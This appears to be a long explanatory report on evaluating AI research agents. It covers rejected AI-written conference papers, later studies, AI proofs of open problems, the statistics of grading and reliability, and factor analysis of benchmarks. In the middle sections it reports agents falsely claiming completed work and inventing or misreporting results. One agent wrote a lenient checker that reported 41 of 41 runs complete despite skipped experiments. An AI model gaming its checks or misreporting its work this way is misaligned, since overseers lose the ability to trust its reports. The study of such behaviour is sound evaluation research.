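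In each main run, Claude Opus 4.8 worked inside OpenClaw with $3,000 of model credits, rented graphics processors and open access to the web. It had five days at first, and the researchers added a sixth after the agents submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "weak reject". The researchers then graded the final papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. The personality paper scored 2 (reject) and the alarm paper scored 1 (strong reject).

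The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete manuscripts, so engineering was not the obstacle. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, but this never happened. The graders also found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and close to their own early approaches.

The agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes, and the first is poor judgement of what makes research publishable. The agents rejected promising hypotheses after small experiments on synthetic or hand-picked data. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded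 that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human graders later made. The agents then added caveats and narrowed their claims. They did not backtrack effectively either. The alarm agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never went back to look for a seventh, although 110 hours remained before the original deadline.

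The other two failures were more mundane. The agents judged their resources poorly, and both runs ended with less than half of the model credits spent. They also drifted from their instructions, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

OpenClaw might have caused some of these failures. A bug had forced it to reset the alarm agent's session 14 times, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent clearly improved on the first by finding a dataset with real changes instead of artificial ones, but it repeated nearly all the other failures. It mismanaged its money in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left.

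### How far could bias explain the rejections?

Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon. The core team designed the test and interpreted the logs, and one member was also an author of the original alarm paper. The graders had their own answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers.

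The reviews contain a trace of this. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the personality paper, wrote in a side note that it "basically misses the point of our paper". A good answer to the same question might well have made a different point. But inferring a general impossibility from a few failed signals would be a fault in any paper. So would using a measure that Africa considered potentially circular, since the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then scored it by counting words typical of that trait.

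How to describe the failures is more open to dispute. The core team sees a lack of creativity and judgement, while some of their co-authors see bad reasoning or an inability to let go of an early idea. The evaluation's design may also have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had nothing worth publishing. This could have pushed the alarm agent towards its sweeping negative claim.

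The team published both reviews, the forecasts made before the runs, and the personality agent's logs so that readers could judge for themselves. It held back the alarm agent's paper and detailed logs because the original alarm paper was not yet public. The twelve forecasters gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, so the result surprised few of them. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that Arvind Narayanan, one of the project's leaders, is "very open" to the limits on judgement and creativity shifting quickly.

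### What newer models have done since

CRUX plans new experiments every one to two months, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, and Kirgis and colleagues have announced shadow evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Newer models have already overtaken those three. The closest evidence on their successors comes from two studies published in October 2026, neither of which had a finished paper's authors grade the results.

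In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also stated what each follow-up would have to establish to succeed. An AI agent received the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction, and the full list of success conditions. The test is less open than a shadow evaluation because the agent receives the judging criteria in advance.

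Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met every condition. The standard was strict, because a paper had to pass every item on its lists. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, passed about 84% of the items concerning the research itself. If a list had 20 items and each passed independently at that rate, only about 3% of papers would pass them all. Many failures were also clerical, with 128 papers lacking adequate files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments. The judge faulted fewer papers, 83, for missing the scientific targets. When Lee and colleagues relaxed the standard to 90% of the items, four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers met the scientists' conditions for success.

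Comparing older and newer models is more informative, since they faced the same tasks and the same judge. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the July shadow evaluations, passed 60% of the research items, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 80%. Honesty improved even more. The judge found false claims of completed work in nine of Opus 4.8's papers, two of Opus 5.5's and one of GPT-6 Astra's. The ranking calls for some caution because GPT-6 Astra was the judge.

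The figure for Opus 4.8 seems inconsistent with the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in the same model's final papers. They had instructed the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five cases of invented or misreported results before they reached a draft. This suggests that some of the dishonesty Lee and colleagues found depends on the instructions and scaffold as well as the model. The two teams also searched differently, one with people reading logs and code and the other with an AI judge working through a list.

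Some of the July failures persisted. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found agents checking their own work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments, left four out of its schedule, and then wrote a checker that compared the results with the schedule instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 out of 41 runs complete. In 34 runs, an agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it.

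In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let the agent choose even the research question. The instructions set only a broad area, societal problems that can be studied with open data. In each of five consecutive runs, GPT-6.1 Sol proposed 15 to 17 questions, chose one, carried out the study on a laptop within about 12 working hours, and revised its paper after a model from another company reviewed it. It received no research advice from people. AI reviewers from two other model families judged the papers to be at or near the level of an academic workshop, well below that of a main conference.

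In one run, an agent tested whether a certain kind of satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands. In a planned control, scrambled data changed the results as much as the real data did, but the first draft's abstract still reported an improvement. The AI reviewer, which had access to all the records, caught this, and the agent withdrew the claim. In July, by contrast, the agents had mostly answered criticism with more hedging.

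The system was weaker at choosing questions. Four of the five studies relied on the same recent type of satellite data, and in 19 of 20 outside reviews the reviewer thought the study's design made the main answer partly predictable. Fujimura himself calls this the system's weakest point. Because no humans graded the results, Fujimura's study is better evidence that such a system can complete research unaided than that the research is good.

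### Unsolved problems as tests

While these agents struggled to write a publishable paper, other agents were settling some of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. One concerned 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be satisfied. The formula is made up of clauses with up to three variables each, and a solution must satisfy every clause. Trying every combination of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every algorithm needs exponential time on the hardest formulas, meaning at least about 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ > 0.

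On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof checked by the program Lean. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

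Other results came just before and after. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture from OpenAI. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no practical method can do even slightly better than the standard approximate ones. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a long-sought method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They credited the main ideas entirely to the model 6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

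No model can have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem, and no developer can tune a system to it. In the terms used earlier, the method is completely open but the standard of success is fixed in advance, because a proof either holds or does not. Few tests give better evidence of the upper bound of a system's ability. But each problem can be used only once, and a failed attempt earns no partial score. Unlike a shadow evaluation, a list of solved problems also doesn't show how many others the same systems tried and failed to solve.

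### What accounts for the difference?

| | Model | Who set the question | What decided success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Authors of unpublished papers | The same authors' reviews | Both papers rejected |
| Lee and colleagues, October 2026 | Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Scientists, with a list of conditions | An AI judge with the list | None of 135 papers met every condition |
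| Fujimura, October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | The agent, within a broad area | AI reviewers | At or near workshop level |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October 2026 | Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Complexity theorists, long before | A proof | Hypothesis refuted |

A larger budget probably explains the least. The Opus 4.8 agents left more than half of their credits unspent, so more money would not have made them succeed. Lee and colleagues set no time limit and found no sign that an agent did better on the papers it spent longer on. A breakthrough can also take less time than the six days of the shadow evaluations. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 that a startup's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, on its third day. However, elapsed days are a crude measure because a system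 can run many agents at once. Computing effort also matters in other ways. In early trials of the shadow evaluation, Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers with its reasoning switched off.

Newer models explain more of the difference in results. Claude's rise from 60% to 80% between two versions came on identical tasks, and the systems that solved the open problems were newer than the ones that failed in July. The July rejections therefore don't mark the limit of what AI can do in December. But newer models cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-6 Astra still fell short on open research in the same month that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, though the systems behind that refutation were internal and may be stronger.

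When an answer can be checked, an agent can tell when it has finished and can catch a wrong step before building on it. The compiler agents could check their work this way, but the shadow agents had only opinions to go on. The shadow agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but because both papers were poor, it is unclear whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. If it can tell good research from bad, developers could train models against its verdicts, which would make open-ended research more like a checkable task.

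However, a checker cannot supply the idea for a proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the AI invented a completely new construction for its proof. So the July agents' lack of creativity does not extend to all AI systems, at least when the goal is precisely defined.

The remaining difference is the kind of inquiry. Complexity theorists had stated the Exponential Time Hypothesis precisely and agreed on what would refute it. The personality agent had to decide which traits were worth studying, what evidence would persuade a sceptic and when a result was good enough to publish. Fujimura's agents had to decide what was worth asking, and did this least well. Benchmark designers normally make these decisions before the test begins, so even a very hard benchmark is a poor test of how well an agent makes them.

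The existing studies cannot separate this explanation from the lack of a checkable answer, because the questions that call for the most judgement are also the ones nobody can check automatically. About half of the directions that scientists set in Lee and colleagues' study ask for an improvement on a known measure, such as reaching the same accuracy with fewer samples. The rest are exploratory, such as finding out where a theory fails. Comparing the same agents' results on the two groups would begin to separate the explanations. A stronger test would be to run a shadow evaluation on the systems that solved the open problems.

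## Can open-ended results be graded and repeated well enough to trust?

The App Store experiment was a single run, and the shadow evaluations began with two papers. With so few results, it is unclear whether another run would have gone the same way. Where people graded the work, another grader might have disagreed.

### How much a few runs can establish

If a model gets 70% of 500 independent questions right, the standard error of that score is about 2 percentage points, using the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) for a proportion p on n questions. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, or 4 points either way.

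If evaluators ask 100 questions five times each and the model always repeats its answers, the extra attempts add no information and the margin of error is still about 9 points. Analysts who count those repeated samples as independent get a standard error that is too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing evaluation results, which includes a correction for this.

For one or two runs, it is better to calculate directly from the probabilities. If an agent succeeds with probability p, one success in one run has less than a 5% chance only when p is below 5%, so at 95% confidence that result supports only a success rate above 5%. Two failures in two runs have probability (1 − p)², which stays above 5% until p reaches about 78%. An agent that normally succeeds three times out of four would still fail both runs about 6% of the time. An evaluator would need 14 successes in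 a row to support a success rate above 80% at the same confidence level.

These bounds use only the outcome of each run, but the logs provide further evidence. In the shadow evaluations, two rejections alone could not rule out a 78% success rate. However, similar faults appeared in the logs of both runs and of the repeat with a different model and scaffold, which makes a high success rate much less plausible.

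Researchers can also use logs to correct a benchmark score. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents deal with simulated airline customers under a written policy. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as answer keys that contradicted the policy. When they removed those tasks, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the rise may come from the method, because they started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and dropping failed tasks raises any score. But they checked each fault by hand, and another team had already found many of the same ones.

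Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar scores on the test, but in the logs, simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often.

Reading logs has limits too. Kapoor and colleagues note that the log of one long task can contain hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so readers may miss important events even with AI help. Readers can use a log to understand the run it records, but not to estimate how often another run would go the same way.

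### The luck of the tasks

An agent may do well on one task and badly on another that looks just as hard. Task-sampling error is the uncertainty in a result that comes from having used these few tasks and not others. Psychologists estimate its effect with a reliability formula:

reliability = between-system variance / (between-system variance + system-by-task variance / number of tasks).

Between-system variance measures how much systems differ in their average performance over all tasks of a given kind. System-by-task variance measures how much each system's standing depends on which task it gets. Suppose the second is four times the first. One task then gives a reliability of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, four tasks give 0.5, and sixteen give 0.8, which is a common target. Scores from two separate sets of sixteen tasks would then have a correlation of about 0.8.

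American schools faced this problem around 1990, when reformers wanted to replace multiple-choice tests with practical work. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) analysed a study in which 186 fifth- and sixth-graders carried out three science investigations. The children determined which paper towel absorbed the most water, used circuits to identify what was inside sealed boxes, and tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dark places. Raters scored both the procedure and the conclusion. The researchers also analysed mathematics tasks, a Californian state science assessment, and hands-on job tests for Marine riflemen and Navy machinists.

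The raters hardly disagreed, and nearly all the measurement error came from the tasks. A child who did well on the paper towels task might do badly on the bugs task. This student-task interaction accounted for 82% of the variation in scores in the science study, and for nearly half in the mathematics and state assessments. In the science study, one task scored by one rater had a reliability of 0.15. Shavelson and colleagues calculated that reaching 0.8 would take about 23 tasks in science, 15 in mathematics, 8 in the state assessment and 35 for the riflemen.

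The children's scores also depended on when they did each task. When 26 of them did two of the investigations in both May and October, many were better at one in May and at the other in October. A later reanalysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, concluded that much of the apparent task error came from this combination of task and occasion. For an AI agent, the equivalent of an occasion is a run. If an evaluator runs each task only once, nobody can tell whether an agent is bad at a task or was unlucky that time.

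An agent's results also depend on its scaffold. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to 22 agent benchmarks. On the nine they studied most closely, rankings of complete systems (a model in a particular scaffold) had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99. For rankings of the models themselves, reliability was between 0.15 and 0.84, because a model's lead in one scaffold often shrank or vanished in another. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised these figures by at most 0.10. But the benchmarks already had between 33 and 307 tasks each, so this doesn't show that two tasks would be enough.

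Hardy and colleagues also give a statistical argument for breadth. They project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. The gain applies to claims about agents' work in general, so a buyer who needs only one kind of work doesn't benefit from it.

The argument is much harder to act on with open-ended tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. Sixteen shadow evaluations of one agent would need $48,000 in model credits, at $3,000 each, and the researchers who wrote sixteen unpublished papers would have to take part.

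### How far expert graders agree

The raters of the school investigations had detailed scoring guides for set tasks. Nobody has such a guide for original research, and researchers who judge it disagree far more than those raters did.

NeurIPS, the AI conference that received the two shadowed papers, has measured the disagreement twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that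 the other accepted.

More recent data suggest little change. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores from ICLR, another leading conference, to simulate second committees for 2017 to 2025. Huang estimated disagreement at 20–25%, with no robust trend. These figures may be slightly low, since the method underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper.

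Much of this disagreement reflects differences of opinion more than carelessness. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, estimated that after correcting for harsh and lenient markers, half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from views that other reviewers did not share. Even people who know the papers deeply disagree. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that when co-authors ranked their joint papers, they disagreed roughly a third of the time.

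Reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between review scores and later citations among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014, but they did find one among the rejected papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but this gives some reason to trust a clear rejection, such as those in the shadow evaluations, more than a narrow acceptance.

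Experts show similar disagreement when grading professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, for which experts compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. This disagreement matters less for a model's overall score, which combined nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, because individual graders' errors partly cancel out. An evaluation with two tasks and one grader per task can't rely on errors cancelling out in this way.

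Small studies can fail when graders disagree. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared agents with and without added instructions on a medical research task. Experts' ratings of the two groups' work differed by 0.39 points on average, but two experts rating the same piece of work differed by 0.67 points.

Agreement also depends on the question. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Two experts agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time, but on how significant it was only 60% of the time. Even the first figure is flattering. Statisticians correct for lucky agreement with Cohen's kappa,

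κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Most of the criticisms were correct, so experts who answered "correct" by habit would have agreed about 80% of the time anyway, and kappa for correctness was only 0.28. Kappa for significance was 0.31.

### AI models as judges

Because experts are slow and expensive, many evaluators ask another AI model to grade. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 such judgements and found a limit that more questions cannot remove. If one judge awards all the marks, reliability can never exceed

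between-system variance / (between-system variance + system-by-judge variance).

System-by-judge variance measures how far a judge favours particular systems compared with other judges. Adding questions does not reduce it, because the judge brings the same preferences to every question. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the limit was about 0.80 for a panel of six current judges, and 0.60 once Anand added three more, including a deliberately weak one. Adding a second judge can therefore help more than adding hundreds of questions. The October study of 135 AI-written papers used a single AI judge that was also one of the systems being ranked, so testing more conditions would not have made its ranking much more trustworthy.

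The limit rose to 0.99, so it almost disappeared, when the judge chose the better of two answers instead of marking each one separately. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can largely cancel this bias by having the judge compare each pair in both orders.

AI judges can agree on a ranking and still differ in strictness. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had five AI judges score models' answers to 820 reasoning problems, most of which had detailed rubrics. The judges ranked the models almost identically, but the most lenient gave scores up to 8.2 points higher than the strictest. Scores from different judges therefore cannot be compared without a correction.

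A rubric seems to matter most when judges grade how important something is. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two successive models from one family graded the seriousness of 171 omissions from clinical notes without a rubric, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.18). Two models from different families reached 0.66 with a rubric. The pairs of judges were different, so the rubric may not explain the whole gain.

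Developers often defend an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), an AI judge rated conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects, and it agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The kappa between experts was 0.45 to 0.64, so matching their level of agreement is a modest standard.

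Graders can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both graded papers by counting their references. AI judges from the same model family may likewise agree because they share a bias. Anand found that judges from different families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so a panel of closely related models provides fewer independent opinions than it has judges.

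### Letting the public vote

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses its visitors as graders. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings. A model rated d points above another should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, so a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of them.

The requests are varied and open-ended, and the large number of votes keeps sampling error small. But the voters are whoever visits the site, and they may prefer a confident or attractive answer to a correct one they don't have time to check.

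The best-known criticism comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), in which Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. They argued that a few large companies could test many versions, publish the best result and collect far more of the voting data than developers of open models. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about two standard errors above their true level by luck alone.

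Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors, that its own policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to every developer, and that it publishes ratings only for the versions developers release. Arena answered the charge of secrecy better than it answered the statistical problem. New votes after a release should gradually correct a lucky score, but a developer that has tested 27 versions has also learned a good deal about what voters like, and new votes won't remove that advantage.

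### Reporting only the successes

Kirgis and colleagues fear that developers may announce only their accepted AI-written papers. The NeurIPS data also show how misleading this could be. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had about a 15% chance of acceptance by the other, so a developer with ten papers of that standard would have about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance.

The same applies to striking demonstrations. One success in one run supports a success rate above 5%. One success in an unknown number of runs proves that the system can do the task, but gives almost no evidence of how often it succeeds.

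### Which remedies help most?

Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published open-world evaluation they surveyed lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or costs reported alongside results. They recommend that evaluations include all four.

Published logs let outsiders check how evaluators interpreted a run and look for anything the evaluators missed. They don't make a run repeatable, especially on the live internet, where an agent may find information next year that doesn't exist today. They also can't reveal unreported runs. For that, evaluators would have to announce their runs in advance and account for every one.

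Recording interventions takes little effort and prevents readers from crediting an agent with a person's work, but it still requires judgement. In the App Store experiment, the evaluators blamed a crash on the scaffold rather than the agent. A stricter evaluator testing the complete system might have counted it as a failure.

Repeated runs do the most to show how often an agent succeeds. Five successes in five runs raise the lower bound on its success rate from 5% to 55%. Yet Anand audited 628 AI papers and found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation was run more than once. Repetition need not be expensive, since the app cost only $25 to build and submit, though each extra submission would have taken up Apple's reviewers' time. An evaluator with a budget for 16 runs who wants to compare agents' general ability should use 16 different tasks, because that reduces the error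 from both the choice of tasks and luck in individual runs. Someone who needs to know whether an agent is reliable at one job should repeat that job 16 times.

Cost per success lets us compare cheap, unreliable agents with expensive, reliable ones. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success, while one that costs $100 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $125. But someone also has to check which attempts succeeded, and if an expert charges $50 per check, the costs per success rise to $1,200 and about $188. The cheap agent is therefore nearly competitive when an automatic test can do the checking, but costs more than six times as much per success when only an expert can judge the work.

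## Is there one general ability for a broad test to measure?

An evaluator who compares agents' general ability by giving them sixteen different tasks assumes that results on different tasks have something in common. If they don't, the average score depends entirely on which tasks the evaluator picked. Anyone who builds a leaderboard by combining many benchmark scores into one number makes the same assumption.

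Psychologists have argued about a similar assumption since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Researchers now apply Spearman's method to AI models, with benchmarks in place of mental tests.

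### How one factor can explain many scores

Benchmarks use different units, so analysts first rescale each one to give it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the simplest factor model, the score of model i on benchmark j is then

zᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the model's general ability, on a scale that also has a standard deviation of 1. The loading λⱼ shows how closely scores on benchmark j track that ability. The remainder eᵢⱼ is the part of the score specific to that benchmark, including luck. If the remainders are unrelated to g and to each other, two benchmarks share only g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72.

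Nobody can observe g, so analysts estimate each benchmark's loading on it from the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose the first two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.72, and a third has a correlation of 0.63 with the first and 0.56 with the second. The square of the first loading is then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. Four benchmarks have six correlations but only four loadings, so a one-factor model may not fit them, in which case the analyst adds a second factor.

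If the general factor were strong, evaluators would need only a few benchmarks to measure it, because the remainders tend to cancel out in an average. If every loading is 0.85, the average of four benchmarks correlates at about 0.96 with g. If every loading is 0.5, the same precision takes about 31 benchmarks. But even a perfect measure of g cannot predict a benchmark's remainder, which makes up 36% of the variation in its scores when the loading is 0.8.

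Whatever g is, scores for two unrelated abilities can be correlated because developers improve both every year. If the scores have correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with release date, and nothing else links them, they will have a correlation of 0.72 with each other. Some researchers therefore subtract the effect of release date or model size from every score and check how much correlation is left.

### One factor, three factors or eight?

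The study with the most models, Ilić and Gignac's (2024) *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and larger models tended to score higher on the general factor. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor achievement rather than intelligence, because they saw little evidence of skill with unfamiliar problems.

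Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, instead found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They interpreted the factors as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors include long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. They kept adding factors as long as each explained more variation than a single task would, and they wanted the whole set to explain 85%. They also required the factors to be uncorrelated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, points out that this requirement hides a general factor, because the analysis has to divide what all the tasks share among the uncorrelated factors. The eight factors are therefore compatible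 with one strong general ability.

The eight-factor study also suggests that results on a few tests can predict results on many. Maimon and colleagues took 20 models out of the analysis one at a time and estimated each model's results on all 44 tasks from its results on 12 of them. The average squared error was 0.095, on a scale where guessing the average every time would give an error of about 1. However, the 12 tasks were the ones the factors explained best, so an evaluator who picked 12 at random would probably do worse.

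Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examines what the general factor might be. In results from a public leaderboard of open models, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and closely followed model size. According to Zhu, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted the score expected for a model of each size. Size therefore explains only about a quarter of the correlation. Kearns got a better fit, and better predictions of tests left out of the analysis, by treating size as contributing to several abilities.

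Krakauer suggests that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised, but acknowledges that the comparison includes far too few recent models. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one dimension accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, the figure was 64%. The scores of four models can vary in at most three dimensions, so the largest would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. When Krakauer instead added models to one growing sample, the figure stayed above 90%.

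Krakauer also removed the general dimension from five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. Most of this negative average comes from the arithmetic, so it is weak evidence of a trade-off between abilities. When five benchmarks have nearly equal loadings on the general dimension, what is left of their scores must add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

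Scores on competition mathematics and hard science questions still rose and fell together (0.59), as did scores on school arithmetic and programming (0.53). These exceptions may reflect narrower groups of abilities beneath the general one, although the result comes from only 19 models.

### Twelve benchmarks in July 2026

Zhu's study is the most useful for current models because it tests both how many factors there are and whether the extra ones help predict anything. The data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. After dropping models with too few scores, Zhu had twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main tests use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

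Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work: GDPval's professional assignments, a set of command-line jobs, and two tests of agents that deal with simulated customers. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific problems, long documents and following instructions. Zhu wanted to know whether the economic benchmarks measure something the others don't.

Zhu kept only factors that accounted for more variance than random data of the same size could produce. The twelve rescaled benchmarks have a total variance of 12. The largest factor accounted for 9.53 of it, compared with at most about 1.79 in random data. The second accounted for 0.91, less than the 1.57 that random data could produce, so by this rule there is only one factor.

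Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then subtracted the date trend from every benchmark and allowed three factors, since a single factor's share would always be 100%. The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop is wide, from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points. Part of the date trend is real improvement in newer models, so subtracting it removes some actual ability along with any coincidence of timing.

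The four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four loaded mainly on the same one. But two benchmarks outside this group, a test of factual knowledge and a set of hard command-line tasks, loaded on it more strongly than the group's two customer tests did, so "economic" is a doubtful name for that factor.

In Zhu's prediction test, by contrast, three factors predicted the economic benchmarks better than a plain average did. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or the three factors. For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77.1% of the variation and the three factors explained 80.8%, a reduction in squared error of 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). These predictions used ridge regression, a linear method that predicts a score from a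 weighted sum and keeps the weights small.

When Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of thresholds, the three factors instead increased the squared error by about 0.2. Zhu had not chosen a method in advance but put more trust in the linear ones, which made smaller errors. That is reasonable, since tree methods usually need more than 96 examples, but the evidence for several useful dimensions would be stronger if both kinds of method agreed.

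The extra factors helped the linear methods at least as much with the eight other benchmarks as with the four economic ones. They seem to capture something about tests in general, so they give little reason to treat paid work as a separate ability. Zhu also predicted each economic benchmark with the other three still among the predictors, and hiding all four at once would be a stricter test.

One average therefore captures most of the differences between models, but mainly because the sample includes both weak and strong ones. Even the three-factor prediction was typically wrong by 0.43 standard deviations. Suppose a buyer is choosing among the latest models, whose scores are spread only half as widely. With errors that large, the prediction would explain only a quarter of the variation in their scores, so the buyer would learn much more from testing the models on the work they need done.

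These numbers are based on July's models and tests. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out later, and Artificial Analysis has since changed its set of tests.

### Why do scores rise together?

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes two possible explanations for models' benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, many abilities are separate, and developers work on each one separately because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

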